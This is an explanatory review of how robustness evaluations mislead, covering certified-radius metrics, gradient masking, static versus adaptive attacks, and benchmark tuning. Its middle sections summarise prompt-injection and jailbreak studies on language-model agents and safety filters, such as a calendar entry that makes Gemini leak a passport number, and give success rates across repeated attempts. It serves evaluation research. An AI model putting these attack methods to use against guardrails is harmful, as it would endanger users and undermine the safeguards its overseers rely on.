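Sun and colleagues surveyed 13 papers on general-purpose randomized smoothing, published at four leading conferences between 2020 and 2024, to find out how much the field relied on ACR. Ten of the papers customised the model and claimed a new record. Eight of these ten reported ACR, and seven based their claim on ACR alone, without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

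They also compared five published training methods with Gaussian training, the simplest one, which just adds random noise to the training images. The test used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. All five raised ACR but left more images with a p_A near zero. At σ = 1, Gaussian training classified 51.5% of images correctly, while the other methods classified between 39.5% and 45.7% correctly.

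Training itself had shifted towards easy images, those with a p_A above 0.5. The researchers roughly measured each image's influence by the size of the model adjustment computed from it during training. With Gaussian training, an easy image had 0.45 times as much influence as a hard one. With CAT-RS, the method that held the ACR record, it had 4.28 times as much. The ratios for three other methods were between 0.78 and 1.00, so CAT-RS is an extreme case.

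### A record from easy examples

Sun and colleagues then tried to beat the record by concentrating on easy images deliberately. They made three changes to Gaussian training:

- Partway through training, they discarded every image whose p_A was below a threshold of 0.4 or 0.5. This removed 9% of the training images at σ = 0.25, 20% at σ = 0.5 and 42% at σ = 1.
- They showed the model images with a large estimated radius more often.
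- For images that the model already handled well, they searched for noise of the same overall size that would still fool it, and trained on that.

Their model had the highest ACR on CIFAR-10 at all three noise levels: 0.564 against 0.562 for CAT-RS at σ = 0.25, 0.760 against 0.757 at σ = 0.5, and 0.844 against 0.815 at σ = 1. Only the lead at σ = 1 is large. At σ = 0.25, the average over three repeat runs was 0.5613, slightly below CAT-RS's 0.562. On ImageNet, the method set no record but achieved 85% to 97% of the best earlier method's gain over Gaussian training.

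At σ = 1, discarding hard images alone raised ACR from 0.534 to 0.665, short of the old record. The other two changes together reached 0.818 without it, beating the record. Discarding hard images was not always harmful. At σ = 0.25, doing only that left ordinary accuracy almost unchanged and raised certified accuracy at radii of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.

The full results at σ = 1 show where the extra ACR came from:

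| Training method | ACR | Certified accuracy at radius 0 | At 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.534 | 51.5% | 36.5% | 23.8% | 6.0% |
| CAT-RS | 0.815 | 43.2% | 37.2% | 31.0% | 19.3% |
| All three changes | 0.844 | 42.0% | 36.5% | 31.1% | 20.6% |

The record model misclassifies almost ten more images in every 100 than the Gaussian model when there is no attack. But it is certified correct on more than three times as many images against an attacker with a budget of 2.0. A buyer who sees only that ACR rose by 58% would not know about either difference.

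These losses look smaller if the user can choose σ. Sun and colleagues recommend comparing methods at each radius using the noise level at which each method does best. In their CIFAR-10 results, CAT-RS then beats Gaussian training at every listed radius above zero, for example by 58.8% to 50.0% at a radius of 0.5 and by 38.5% to 23.8% at 1.0. Gaussian training wins only at radius zero, by 81.3% to 76.3%. Much of the progress measured with ACR was therefore real, and the paper acknowledges that the field has advanced. The problem with ACR is that it can rise by the same amount whether a method improves at the radius a user cares about or only far beyond it.

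The experiment shows that favouring easy images is enough to match the record, but it is not evidence that earlier researchers gamed the metric on purpose. ACR was a standard measure, and Sun and colleagues write that researchers were largely unaware of its faults. Most methods did not train on ACR directly, because it is calculated by counting votes and so provides no gradient for training.

### Reporting the whole distribution of p_A

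Sun and colleagues propose publishing the full distribution of p_A instead of the average certified radius, measured with a large N such as 100,000. Here p_A has to mean the share of noisy copies that the base classifier gets right, because otherwise the constant classifier would have a perfect p_A of 1 on every input. With this definition, the constant classifier in the two-class example would have a p_A of 1 on half the inputs and 0 on the other half, which makes its failure obvious.

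A reader can use the distribution of p_A to calculate certified accuracy for other settings without rerunning the model. Suppose a user wants a radius of 0.5 on a small device that can run only 100 copies per image, with σ = 1 and α = 0.01. An image then needs a p_A of at least 0.81 to be certified. In the record model's distribution, 31.6% of the test images reach this level, so the user can expect about that certified accuracy. A reader can also recover the distribution of p_A from a published curve of certified accuracy, as long as the original N was large.

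The drawback is that there is often no overall winner, because one model counts as better only if, for every threshold from 0.5 to 1, a larger share of its inputs reaches that threshold. On CIFAR-10, Gaussian training was best for thresholds between 0.5 and about 0.65 at every noise level. At σ = 0.5, the model with the record ACR was the worst for thresholds below 0.75. A user who has to pick one model must still decide which radius matters.

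### Use of ACR since 2025

There appears to be no published rebuttal, but researchers still use the metric. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, claim new records in both certified accuracy and ACR. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) treats both as important quantities. *Robust Knowledge Graph Embedding via Denoising* (2025) extends ACR beyond images to models of databases that link facts, after dividing it by σ. The division removes the advantage of adding more noise, but the score still depends on N.

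Other recent work states its main results in certified accuracy, including Park and colleagues, Lin and colleagues, and Sadig, Maleki and colleagues (2026) in *CEAR*. However, *CEAR* claims higher certified accuracy "on average", and an average over radii can again hide lower accuracy at one radius. *Position* (2025), a paper on certification and security, says more generally that practitioners lack clear criteria for evaluating certification schemes.

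Three of the four researchers who criticised ACR have since followed their own advice and reported certified accuracy radius by radius. Their paper, *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025), presents a system that chooses σ separately for each input. In one version, the system sends each image to one of two specialist models. Images that suit heavy noise go to the model they had trained on easy examples to expose ACR's flaw. They use it here because it performs so well at large radii.

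## Testing against weak or fixed attacks

Suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 test images right, and an attacker who stays within the perturbation budget could fool it on 60 of those 90. Its true robust accuracy is 30%. A tester whose attack finds only 15 of those 60 errors will report 75%. A developer can therefore raise the score without changing the classifier by choosing a weaker attack.

An attack can be weak because the tester stops it too early, or because someone designed it for a different system. A static attack set is a list of attacks that testers chose before they knew the defence. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence. Many defences have looked strong against static attacks but failed against adaptive ones.

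### Gradient masking

Most attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, which indicates how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's error. They take a small step in the direction that increases the error fastest, recalculate the gradient and repeat. Gradient masking occurs when a defence makes the gradient unreliable but does not fix the classifier's mistakes.

Suppose a classifier chooses between two classes and gives the correct one a confidence of 0.9. Each step of the attack lowers the confidence by 0.06, so after seven steps it is 0.48 and the classifier gives the wrong answer. The developer then adds a line of code that rounds the confidence to 0 or 1. Small changes to the image now leave the confidence at 1, so the gradient is zero and the attack has no direction to follow. The tester counts the image as robust. But rounding doesn't change the classifier's answer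 to any image, so the same seven steps would still fool it.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three sources of masking. Some defences include a step with no usable gradient, like the rounding above. Others add randomness, which makes a single gradient calculation unreliable. A third group passes the input through so many calculations that the gradient becomes too small or too large to use. Developers can also cause masking by accident, for example through numerical errors. One warning sign is that random guessing finds errors a gradient attack missed.

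### Published defences that failed a second test

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine supposedly withstood an attacker with full access to the model, but none had been proven to. Seven relied on masked gradients. Within each paper's threat model, the team broke six of these completely and the seventh partly. Four of the seven had an accuracy of 0% under the new attacks, and the others had 5%, 9% and 55%. Some of these figures are for the defence's main idea alone, without the extra training its developers had suggested.

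The two defences without masking kept accuracies of 47% and 15% under the new attacks. The first was a version of adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked images, and its result was consistent with its developers' claims.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimate that the share of defences that their developers tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The team retested thirteen defences from three leading conferences. Almost all the developers had tried adaptive attacks, but the team got around all thirteen defences and found that most added no robustness at all. One defence masked gradients by design, although Athalye and colleagues had shown two years earlier why that fails.

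Many developers had tested their defence with an attack that broke an earlier one, without adapting it. The successful attacks were simpler than the developers' own and used only well-known tools, so the problem was how the developers had tested. Tramèr and colleagues contacted all the developers, and everyone who replied accepted that the attacks worked. The team had chosen the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result is not an estimate of how many defences fail in general.

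Researchers repeated the earlier mistake with graph neural networks, which classify items partly by the links between them, such as citations between scientific papers. An attacker can add or delete links. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2022), surveyed 49 published defences and found that hardly any had been tested against an adaptive attack. Developers usually worked out harmful changes on an undefended network and then applied the same changes to the defended one.

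The team chose seven popular defences before running any experiments and tuned them to be as robust as possible. Even so, adaptive attacks lowered the defences' robustness scores, which summarise accuracy over a range of attack budgets, by 40% on average. Almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended network. Developing a first working attack took about half an hour for one defence and three days for another, which is little effort compared with developing a defence.

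By 2025 the same problem had appeared in language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) say they consider language-model defences to be worse tested than image defences were a decade earlier. They looked at defences against jailbreaks, in which a user tries to make a model break its rules, and against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads. Most developers had tested their defences with fixed lists of old prompts, or with general-purpose attacks that they had not adapted to the defence.

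Companies have since started to report adaptive tests themselves. Anthropic's June 2026 system card, a public report on a model's abilities and risks, has a section on adaptive attackers. The section includes a live bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding weaknesses.

### Combining attacks image by image

Different attacks can fool a classifier on different images. If two attacks each fool it on 40 of 100 images that it normally gets right, its robust accuracy against each attack alone is 60%. Its robust accuracy against both is 20% if the two sets of 40 don't overlap, and 60% if they are the same. A reader can't tell from the two totals how much the sets overlap, so the tester has to count an image as a failure if any attack succeeds on it, as standard attack suites do.

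This way of counting assumes that the attacker can choose a different attack for each image. When an attacker alters a single graph to cause errors across it, every classification depends on the same set of changes. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore selected the single attack that lowered overall accuracy the most at each budget.

Reporting the results of only one attack can hide most of a model's vulnerability. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind tests its Gemini models as agents that can use tools such as email and calendars. In one test, a malicious calendar entry was designed to make Gemini 2.5 leak the user's passport number. One type of attack never succeeded, a second succeeded in 59.6% of conversations, and a third in 94.6%. An attacker would use the third type, so the average success rate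 of 51% understates the risk.

Averaging over attackers can also make a system look safer than it is against the strongest one. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) tested three language models by having each attack itself and the others in 21 scenarios, such as trying to extract a password. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.9% of its battles as defender (25 of 315), but 14.3% of those against its most successful attacker (15 of 105).

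Jain and colleagues also report that pooling all three attackers produced 1.7 to 2.2 times as many different successful inputs as the best attacker alone. This is weaker evidence for combining attacks than it sounds, because the pool had three times as many battles and any difference in wording made two inputs count as different. Each defender's pooled total equals the number of battles it lost, so no two wins against the same defender used the same text. Finding out whether the attackers exposed different weaknesses would require counting the scenarios each one broke.

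### Attack success rate and the number of tries

The attack success rate is also the usual score for language models, but testers may count either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of attacked cases in which at least one attempt does. The two shares are equal if each case gets one try, but they can be far apart if the attacker may try again. If every try has the same chance p of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

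1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attack attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 18% for 10 attempts and 87% for 100. A developer can therefore truthfully advertise a 2% attack success rate for a system that an attacker who keeps trying will probably break.

Attempts on a real system are rarely independent. An average of 2% could also mean that one case in 50 always fails and the other 49 never do, in which case repeating the same attack gains nothing. VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that lie between these extremes. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, prompt injection succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200. Independent attempts would have reached 78.6% within eight, so some cases must have been much harder to break than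 others. Safeguards lowered the figure for 200 attempts to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts.

Attackers succeed more often when they can learn between tries. In the battles that Jain and colleagues ran, the attacker had up to 15 rounds and could see the defender's earlier replies, while the defender started each round afresh. In the first round, the success rate was zero against Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 and 1.0% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Within 15 rounds, the rates reached 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%, respectively, and they were still rising when the battles ended.

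A control experiment on three scenarios tested whether attackers gained from learning or only from repeated tries. An attacker that could see its earlier attempts won 13 of 36 battles, while one that could not won none of 36 with the same number of tries. On another set of battles, giving the defender a memory reduced the attacker's success rate from 57.4% to 31.5%. A test in which the defender remembers everything therefore overstates robustness if real attackers can open a new conversation.

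### Comparing system cards

OpenAI counted differently in its August 2026 update to the GPT-5.6 system card. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, the published rates are averages over attack attempts. For instructions hidden in material that the model reads, the rates were 3.77% for the Sol version, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. For attacks that users typed directly, Sol's rate was about 0.05%.

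| Account | System | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TechRepublic | GPT-5.6 Sol, hidden instructions | Successes among all attempts | 3.77% |
| Jain and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6, 21 scenarios | Battles with a success within 15 rounds | 7.9% |
| VentureBeat | Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | A success within 1 attempt | 17.8% |
| VentureBeat | The same | A success within 200 attempts | 78.6% |
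| Shi and colleagues | Gemini 2.5, calendar test | Conversations in which the best message worked, after 2,160 practice queries | 94.6% |

GPT-5.6's 3.77% is for an average attempt and Opus 4.6's 78.6% is for 200 attempts, so the two figures don't show that GPT-5.6 is twenty times as safe. Comparing 3.77% with 17.8% removes that difference, but the attackers, tasks and safeguards still differ. The rows with 7.9% and 78.6% are both for Opus 4.6, which shows how much the test alone can affect the result.

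The Gemini figure is also for one try per conversation, but that try used the best message from a long search, so the figure is not the success rate of an untested first attempt. Converting OpenAI's average into a rate for 100 tries would require knowing how failures were spread over the cases. Comparisons within one test are safer. For example, the fall from 78.6% to 57.1% for Opus 4.6 is a reasonable measure of what the safeguards added against 200 attempts of that kind.

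### Static and adaptive tests of language-model agents

Shi and colleagues on the Gemini team tested Gemini 2.5 with both fixed and adaptive attacks. They first gave it 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0. These attacks had succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 but succeeded only 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. New attacks developed against Gemini 2.5 then succeeded 94.6% of the time in the calendar test. The team writes that without the adaptive tests they would have overestimated the model's robustness.

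The two results cover different tasks, and the second is for the best single message, so the difference between 18% and 94.6% is not due only to adapting the attack. Gemini 2.5 did improve. Across the adaptive tests the team repeated on both models, attack success rates fell by about 47% on average.

Nasr and colleagues found larger gaps when they tested 12 published defences. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Attacks on MetaSecAlign succeeded 2% of the time on a static benchmark and 96% of the time when they were adaptive. MELON relies partly on the attacker not knowing how it works. An automated attack succeeded against it 76% of the time without that knowledge and 95% of the time with full knowledge. Testing only with these automated attacks would still underestimate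 the danger. On a selected set of cases, one of them succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants in a human competition together broke every case.

He, Wang and colleagues (June 2026) found a smaller average gap in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*. They tested seven defences on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and compared the most successful static attack against each defence with the most successful of six adaptive attacks. The average success rate was 21.7% for the static attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. On a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 11.5 points.

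Part of this rise may come from the choice of test cases. Adaptive attacks are resource-intensive, so the team ran them on 40 cases instead of the 420 in the static test. It chose cases where the undefended model was already vulnerable. The highest success rate against the undefended model also rose, from 46.2% to 57.5%.

Testing static and adaptive attacks on different sets of cases could greatly affect the comparison. Against a filter called PIGuard, the best static attack succeeded in 24 of 420 cases (5.7%), and the best adaptive attack in 20 of 40 (50%). If most of the 24 were among the 40, the static attack would have done about as well on those 40 as the adaptive one. That much overlap is unlikely, and the results of Nasr and colleagues suggest that adapting the attack matters a great deal. But only a static test on the same 40 cases could show how much of the gap comes from the choice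 of cases.

A developer testing a defence called Spotlighting could report average attack success rates and say that adaptive attacks made no difference. The average over attacks fell slightly, from 29.1% in the static test to 28.3% in the adaptive one, but the highest rate rose from 45.7% to 52.5%.

Calling a test "adaptive" doesn't guarantee that it is strong either. The best attack on MetaSecAlign in this study succeeded in 25% of cases, compared with 96% for Nasr and colleagues. The two studies used different models and test cases, and Shi and colleagues observe that more capable models can be easier to attack because they follow instructions better. He and colleagues also present a new defence, which no attack beat in more than 7.5% of the Qwen3-4B cases. This is promising, but the thirteen defences from 2020 are a reason to wait until other researchers have attacked it.

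Jain and colleagues measured how poorly a fixed list of attacks can transfer between models. They saved the attacks from 62 successful battles and replayed each one three times against each of the three defending models. The attacks worked in 67.2% of trials against the model they had originally beaten, and in 11.8% against the others. Attacks that had beaten GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, but those that had beaten Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. A developer therefore starts with an advantage if the attacks on a list were collected from battles against other models.

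### What a fixed test is good for

Static tests are easy to run, anyone can repeat them, and a bad result is conclusive. Mujkanovic and colleagues published their altered graphs as a "bare minimum" test for new defences, because a defence that fails on one of them needs no further study. Passing is much weaker evidence of robustness. One of their seven defences would have passed part of this test if they had left out the attacks designed against it, yet an adaptive attack that changed only 2% of the links lowered its accuracy below 24%.

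Attacks that weren't adapted to a defence can even find failures that adaptive ones miss. Shi and colleagues tested eight defences against three types of attack on Gemini 2.0, and in eight of the 24 combinations the attack developed against the undefended model did better than the adaptive one. They suspect that the defences gave the adaptive attack a poor signal to follow, much as in gradient masking. A careful tester would run both attacks and use whichever result is worse for the defence.

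Not every system faces an expert attacker, either. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers, even though their own attacks got past every filter they tried. In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers judge defences against attackers who could hardly exist. They discuss a published attack on software that detects improper access to hospital records. The attacker was a doctor or nurse who could inspect the detection model and knew much of the week's access log. Even in the version with partial knowledge, the attacker knew around 25,000 entries, whereas Eykholt and colleagues estimate that a doctor would see about 140 of those in a week.

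They think that someone with that much access has already defeated the hospital's ordinary security, and that the many queries needed to prepare an attack should attract attention. They also think that expecting a model to provide near-perfect protection on its own discourages work on partial defences, which could be valuable as one layer of a larger system.

This argument is convincing for a hospital's internal software, where staff can monitor every query, but weaker for a public assistant that reads email from strangers. An attacker can practise on their own account, and the Gemini team spent less than $10 on a highly successful attack against the undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash. The attacker can then send the same message to many users, so one expert can endanger people without singling them out.

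But Eykholt and colleagues are right that the rest of the system matters. When the Gemini team added a written warning to Gemini 2.5's instructions, the attack success rate in the calendar test fell from 94.6% to 6.2%. The team cautions that the warning may work less well against more complicated attacks and could interfere when a user does want to share private data.

Whether a static score misleads depends largely on the claim attached to it. A buyer can check the claim that a system "blocks 98% of the attacks on this public list", and that may be all a low-risk system needs. MetaSecAlign's 2% attack success rate on a static benchmark would have seemed to support a broader claim, "98% robust to prompt injection", which also covers attacks that nobody has tried yet.

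## Choosing the test conditions and training towards them

Even the strongest attack searches only among the changes that the tester allows. The tester chooses what kind of change to test, how severe it can be and where the test data come from, and these choices can determine much of the result before the test begins. A developer who knows them in advance can also train the system for them.

### How the budget can reverse a ranking

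In a hypothetical test, model A's accuracy falls from 90% with no attack to 70% at a perturbation budget of 4/255, 30% at 8/255 and 5% at 12/255. Model B's accuracy falls from 75% to 62%, 45% and 28% at the same budgets. A is more accurate until the budget reaches a point between 5/255 and 6/255, after which B is more accurate. If A's developer publishes the results at 4/255 and B's developer publishes those at 8/255, each can truthfully claim to have the more robust model.

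The ranking of real models can also reverse as the attack budget grows. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) compared eight models on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. One defence was more accurate under attack than a standard adversarially trained model at a budget of 0.05 (about 13/255), but less accurate at 0.15 (about 38/255).

Such reversals are common. RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, uses one fixed budget for each measure of a change's size. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) varied that budget, and nearly every defence changed rank. On CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved by at least five places under one measure of size, and on ImageNet all ten moved by at least two places under another.

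Testers also choose how to measure the size of a change. A limit of 8/255 per colour value allows a faint change across the whole image but forbids a small bright sticker. Scionis and colleagues point out that a model can withstand faint changes across an image and still be weak against large changes to a few pixels, which existing benchmarks do not cover.

Publishing the whole curve would solve the problem of the single budget. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) recommends this, after finding that 12 of 22 robustness papers at three leading conferences gave results for only one budget. Scionis and colleagues instead propose a single score that adds up how far a model falls short of the best known model at each budget. This avoids having to pick a budget, but, as with average certified radius, good results at budgets that don't matter to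 a user can make up for bad ones at the budget that does.

### Budgets and real threats

A complete curve is still of little use if real attackers don't limit themselves to small changes. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued that papers on defences against small changes had mostly studied abstract games unrelated to any specific security concern.

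One of their examples is a person who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to get past software that recognises copyrighted video. Viewers will accept a cropped picture, a wide border or a film of somebody's television screen, as long as they can follow the fight. Pirates do make such changes, which are very large when measured pixel by pixel. A detector could therefore withstand every change of up to 8/255 per pixel and still miss all of these altered videos.

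Gilmer and colleagues classify attackers by what they can change. Some must make changes that nobody could notice. Others only have to preserve the content, as the pirate does, and still others can make an input from scratch as long as it doesn't look suspicious. Gilmer and colleagues ask anyone who studies a set of limits on attackers for security reasons to give at least one realistic case in which those limits would apply. They don't object to research on small changes for other purposes, such as understanding how models generalise.

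A year later, Carlini and colleagues argued for small budgets. Their argument justifies rejecting defences that fail the narrow test, but a developer who advertises a pass needs a different one. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports finding no rigorous justification for the common budget of about 0.03. Researchers had said that the change should be too small to alter the true label, but this would support other budgets equally well.

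Tamponi and colleagues doubt that any universal list could determine which changes to test, since the relevant ones depend on the use, the data and the model. Deliberate attacks matter for a self-driving car, but not necessarily for an epidemiologist who forecasts the spread of a virus. A system that reads CT scans may have to cope with different radiation doses and patient sizes. A shared budget makes results from different laboratories comparable, which is probably why researchers still use one, but that isn't evidence that the budget suits a particular use.

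### Training on distortions that resemble the test

ImageNet-C is the best-known test of how well image classifiers handle natural changes. It consists of ImageNet photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, fog and compression, each at five levels of severity. Developers often raise their scores by adding altered copies of images to the training data, a technique called data augmentation. To keep the test fair, they usually leave out the alterations it contains.

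In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) showed that training can prepare a model for a test corruption even when that corruption is left out of the training images. In a small experiment, they trained models on images overlaid with shifted or otherwise moved copies of themselves. None of the training images had motion blur, but an image overlaid with shifted copies looks rather like a blurred one, and the models did much better on motion-blurred photographs than a model trained on clean images. Training with altered colours gave no such benefit.

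The researchers then directly measured how closely the training alterations resembled the test corruptions. They used a neural network to convert each alteration into a list of numbers describing its visual effect, and calculated the distance between a test corruption and the closest of 100,000 sampled training alterations. Across 512 training schemes, a smaller distance generally went with fewer errors. The rank correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions.

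Only the closest sample matters because a network can learn from rare examples. In an experiment that mixed two distortions in the training data, the error on one of them stayed low until that distortion had almost disappeared from the mix. A developer can therefore benefit from training on the test conditions even if they make up only a small part of the training data.

To test how far the gains carried over, Mintun and colleagues built 30 new corruptions and selected the ten least like those in ImageNet-C. They chose the ten before looking at the augmentation methods' results, and set the severity so that an ordinary model made about as many errors as it did on ImageNet-C. The table gives the reduction in error compared with ordinary training, in percentage points.

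| Training method | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Patch Gaussian | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches of the training images, and AugMix combines many simple alterations. The two methods scored almost the same on ImageNet-C, but on the new corruptions AugMix kept more than half of its gain, while Patch Gaussian kept an eighth. The new test isn't simply harder, because five other models that didn't depend mainly on augmentation showed no consistent decline.

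The new average is also sensitive to which corruptions it includes. If two of the ten had been left out, the average error rate would have been 57.2% for Patch Gaussian and 57.3% for AutoAugment, compared with 57.4% for ordinary training.

### When web data already contain the test

Developers can train a model on the kinds of corruption ImageNet-C tests without intending to. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) points out that the huge image collections now used for training already include blurred, noisy and heavily compressed photographs. A high score may then mean only that the model has seen such images before.

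A newer image benchmark uses six distortions that hardly ever occur on the web, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures or breaking it up into bent vertical lines. Among nine models trained on LAION's web images, the standard deviation of accuracy was about 27 points on this test, compared with an average of about 10 on other common tests, so it separates models that score similarly on the older ones. The best models matched or beat the best of 19 human volunteers, which suggests that some robustness to unfamiliar images is real.

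Low scores on LAION-C are partly due to its design. Li and colleagues chose difficult distortions and set the top severity so that either people or a standard model could do no better than guess. Security cameras often produce blurred images but are unlikely to produce mosaics. LAION-C is the better test of how a model handles something new, but a buyer who expects blurred images still needs to know how the model performs on them.

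### Tuning on the test data

Developers can also adapt a system to a test through its training settings, such as how fast it learns. In domain generalization, a model learns from several sources of data, called domains, and is then tested on one it has never seen. For example, it might learn from photographs, paintings and cartoons, then classify sketches. If a developer tries many settings and keeps those that work best on the sketches, the sketches have influenced the model even though none of them was in its training data.

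Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, observed that some papers in this field did not explain how they had chosen their settings. In response, they built DomainBed, a common test bed with seven image datasets. They compared eight specialised methods with ordinary training, which pools the data from all the training domains and minimises the average error. They tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method and test domain, and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

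They chose between the combinations in three ways: using held-out images from the training domains, leaving out one training domain at a time, and using images from the test domain. They do not consider the third way valid for benchmarking. With each of the three, no method beat the average accuracy of ordinary training by more than one point.

Results on Colored MNIST, a set of coloured handwritten digits, show the effect that choosing on the test domain can have. The relationship between colour and label in this dataset changes from domain to domain. The specialised method in the table is invariant risk minimization, which looks for features that predict the label in the same way in every domain.

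| Settings chosen on | Ordinary training | Invariant risk minimization |
|---|---|---|
| Training domains | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Test domain | 58.5% | 70.2% |

If a developer tuned the new method on the test domain but tuned ordinary training on the training domains, they would report a gain of 18 points. There is no gain when both are tuned on the training domains.

Tuning on the test does not explain every earlier claim. In DomainBed, ordinary training beat the best published results on four datasets, including PACS, where it scored 85.7% against 84.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that the gains came from a larger network, stronger augmentation, careful tuning and, on one dataset, more training data. They add that specialised methods might improve with the same changes. Much of the apparent progress may therefore have come from comparing new methods with a weak version of ordinary training.

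Later work has mostly confirmed the result. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) describes the success of ordinary pooled training as a persistent puzzle. However, it proves that a model can do better by using information about the domain when the right answer for the same input differs between domains. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) found no alternative training objective that was significantly better overall.

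Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, trained 7,402 networks on combinations of data such as video and sound. They call the gains from specialised methods marginal, but their results are more mixed. On diagnosing motor faults, the best method scored 78.2% and ordinary training 69.9%. On recognising kitchen activities from video and sound, a method called MBCD scored 64.9% and ordinary training 59.8%, but MBCD came last on the motor task. Specialised methods can clearly help with some problems, but a method's success on one dataset is poor evidence that it will succeed on another.

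### Language models and familiar safety tests

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) held out whole sources of data to test programs that detect malicious prompts. Fomin trained these detectors on the internal activations of language models, using 18 collections of prompts. With one model, the detector's AUC was 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts. It fell to 0.912 when each collection in turn was left out of the training data and used for testing.

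Many of the collections were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a detector could do well by recognising where a prompt came from. A separate classifier identified the source 96.6% of the time. This is only part of the explanation, because a 12.5-point accuracy gap remained on collections that contained both types of prompt. Standard domain generalization methods did not close the gap.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten safety filters on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. The accuracy of Qwen3Guard-8B, the best filter overall, fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. LlamaGuard-3-8B fell from 51.1% to 24.8%.

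Some of these drops are more meaningful than others, because about 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with only ten of the new ones. LlamaGuard-3-8B let nearly everything through, so it scored well on harmless prompts. Young's totals imply that it blocked about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets, so almost all of its apparent drop comes from the different mix of prompts. By the same calculation, Qwen3Guard-8B blocked about 90% of the harmful public prompts but roughly a third of the harmful new ones, so its drop is real.

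The cause is less certain. Qwen3Guard-8B may have trained on the public prompts or similar ones, but the new prompts were also subtler. Young wrote them to get past filters, and many presented a harmful request as business or research. Young accepts that the results cannot prove that the public prompts were in the training data.

A more direct comparison found a much smaller effect. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) modernised the prompts of a 2024 safety benchmark and tested 14 models on both versions, using the same judge. The average safety score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was only 0.06 lower on the new prompts. Two of the models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, could not have shown a drop, because a filter in front of them blocked every attack prompt. Across the other twelve, the average drop was about 0.07. If developers had tuned their models closely to the wording of the old prompts, the drop would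 probably have been larger.

A developer can also choose between safety benchmarks. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) tested 13 open models on five popular benchmarks, combining each benchmark's prompts with every benchmark's scoring method. The scoring method affected the results more than the prompts did. The choice of benchmark mattered most for models in the middle of the ranking and for those adapted to a specialized field. The benchmarks ranked models similarly on concrete harms such as fraud, but not on privacy or hate, where a developer would have more room to choose a benchmark that makes its model look safer.

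### Specification overfitting and Goodhart's law

To test for a broad goal such as robustness, developers have to turn it into a specific metric. In *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence*, Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2024) use the term "specification overfitting" for when a system improves on that metric at the expense of the goal behind it or of the system's main task. An example is the classifier that set a record for average certified radius at the expense of ordinary accuracy.

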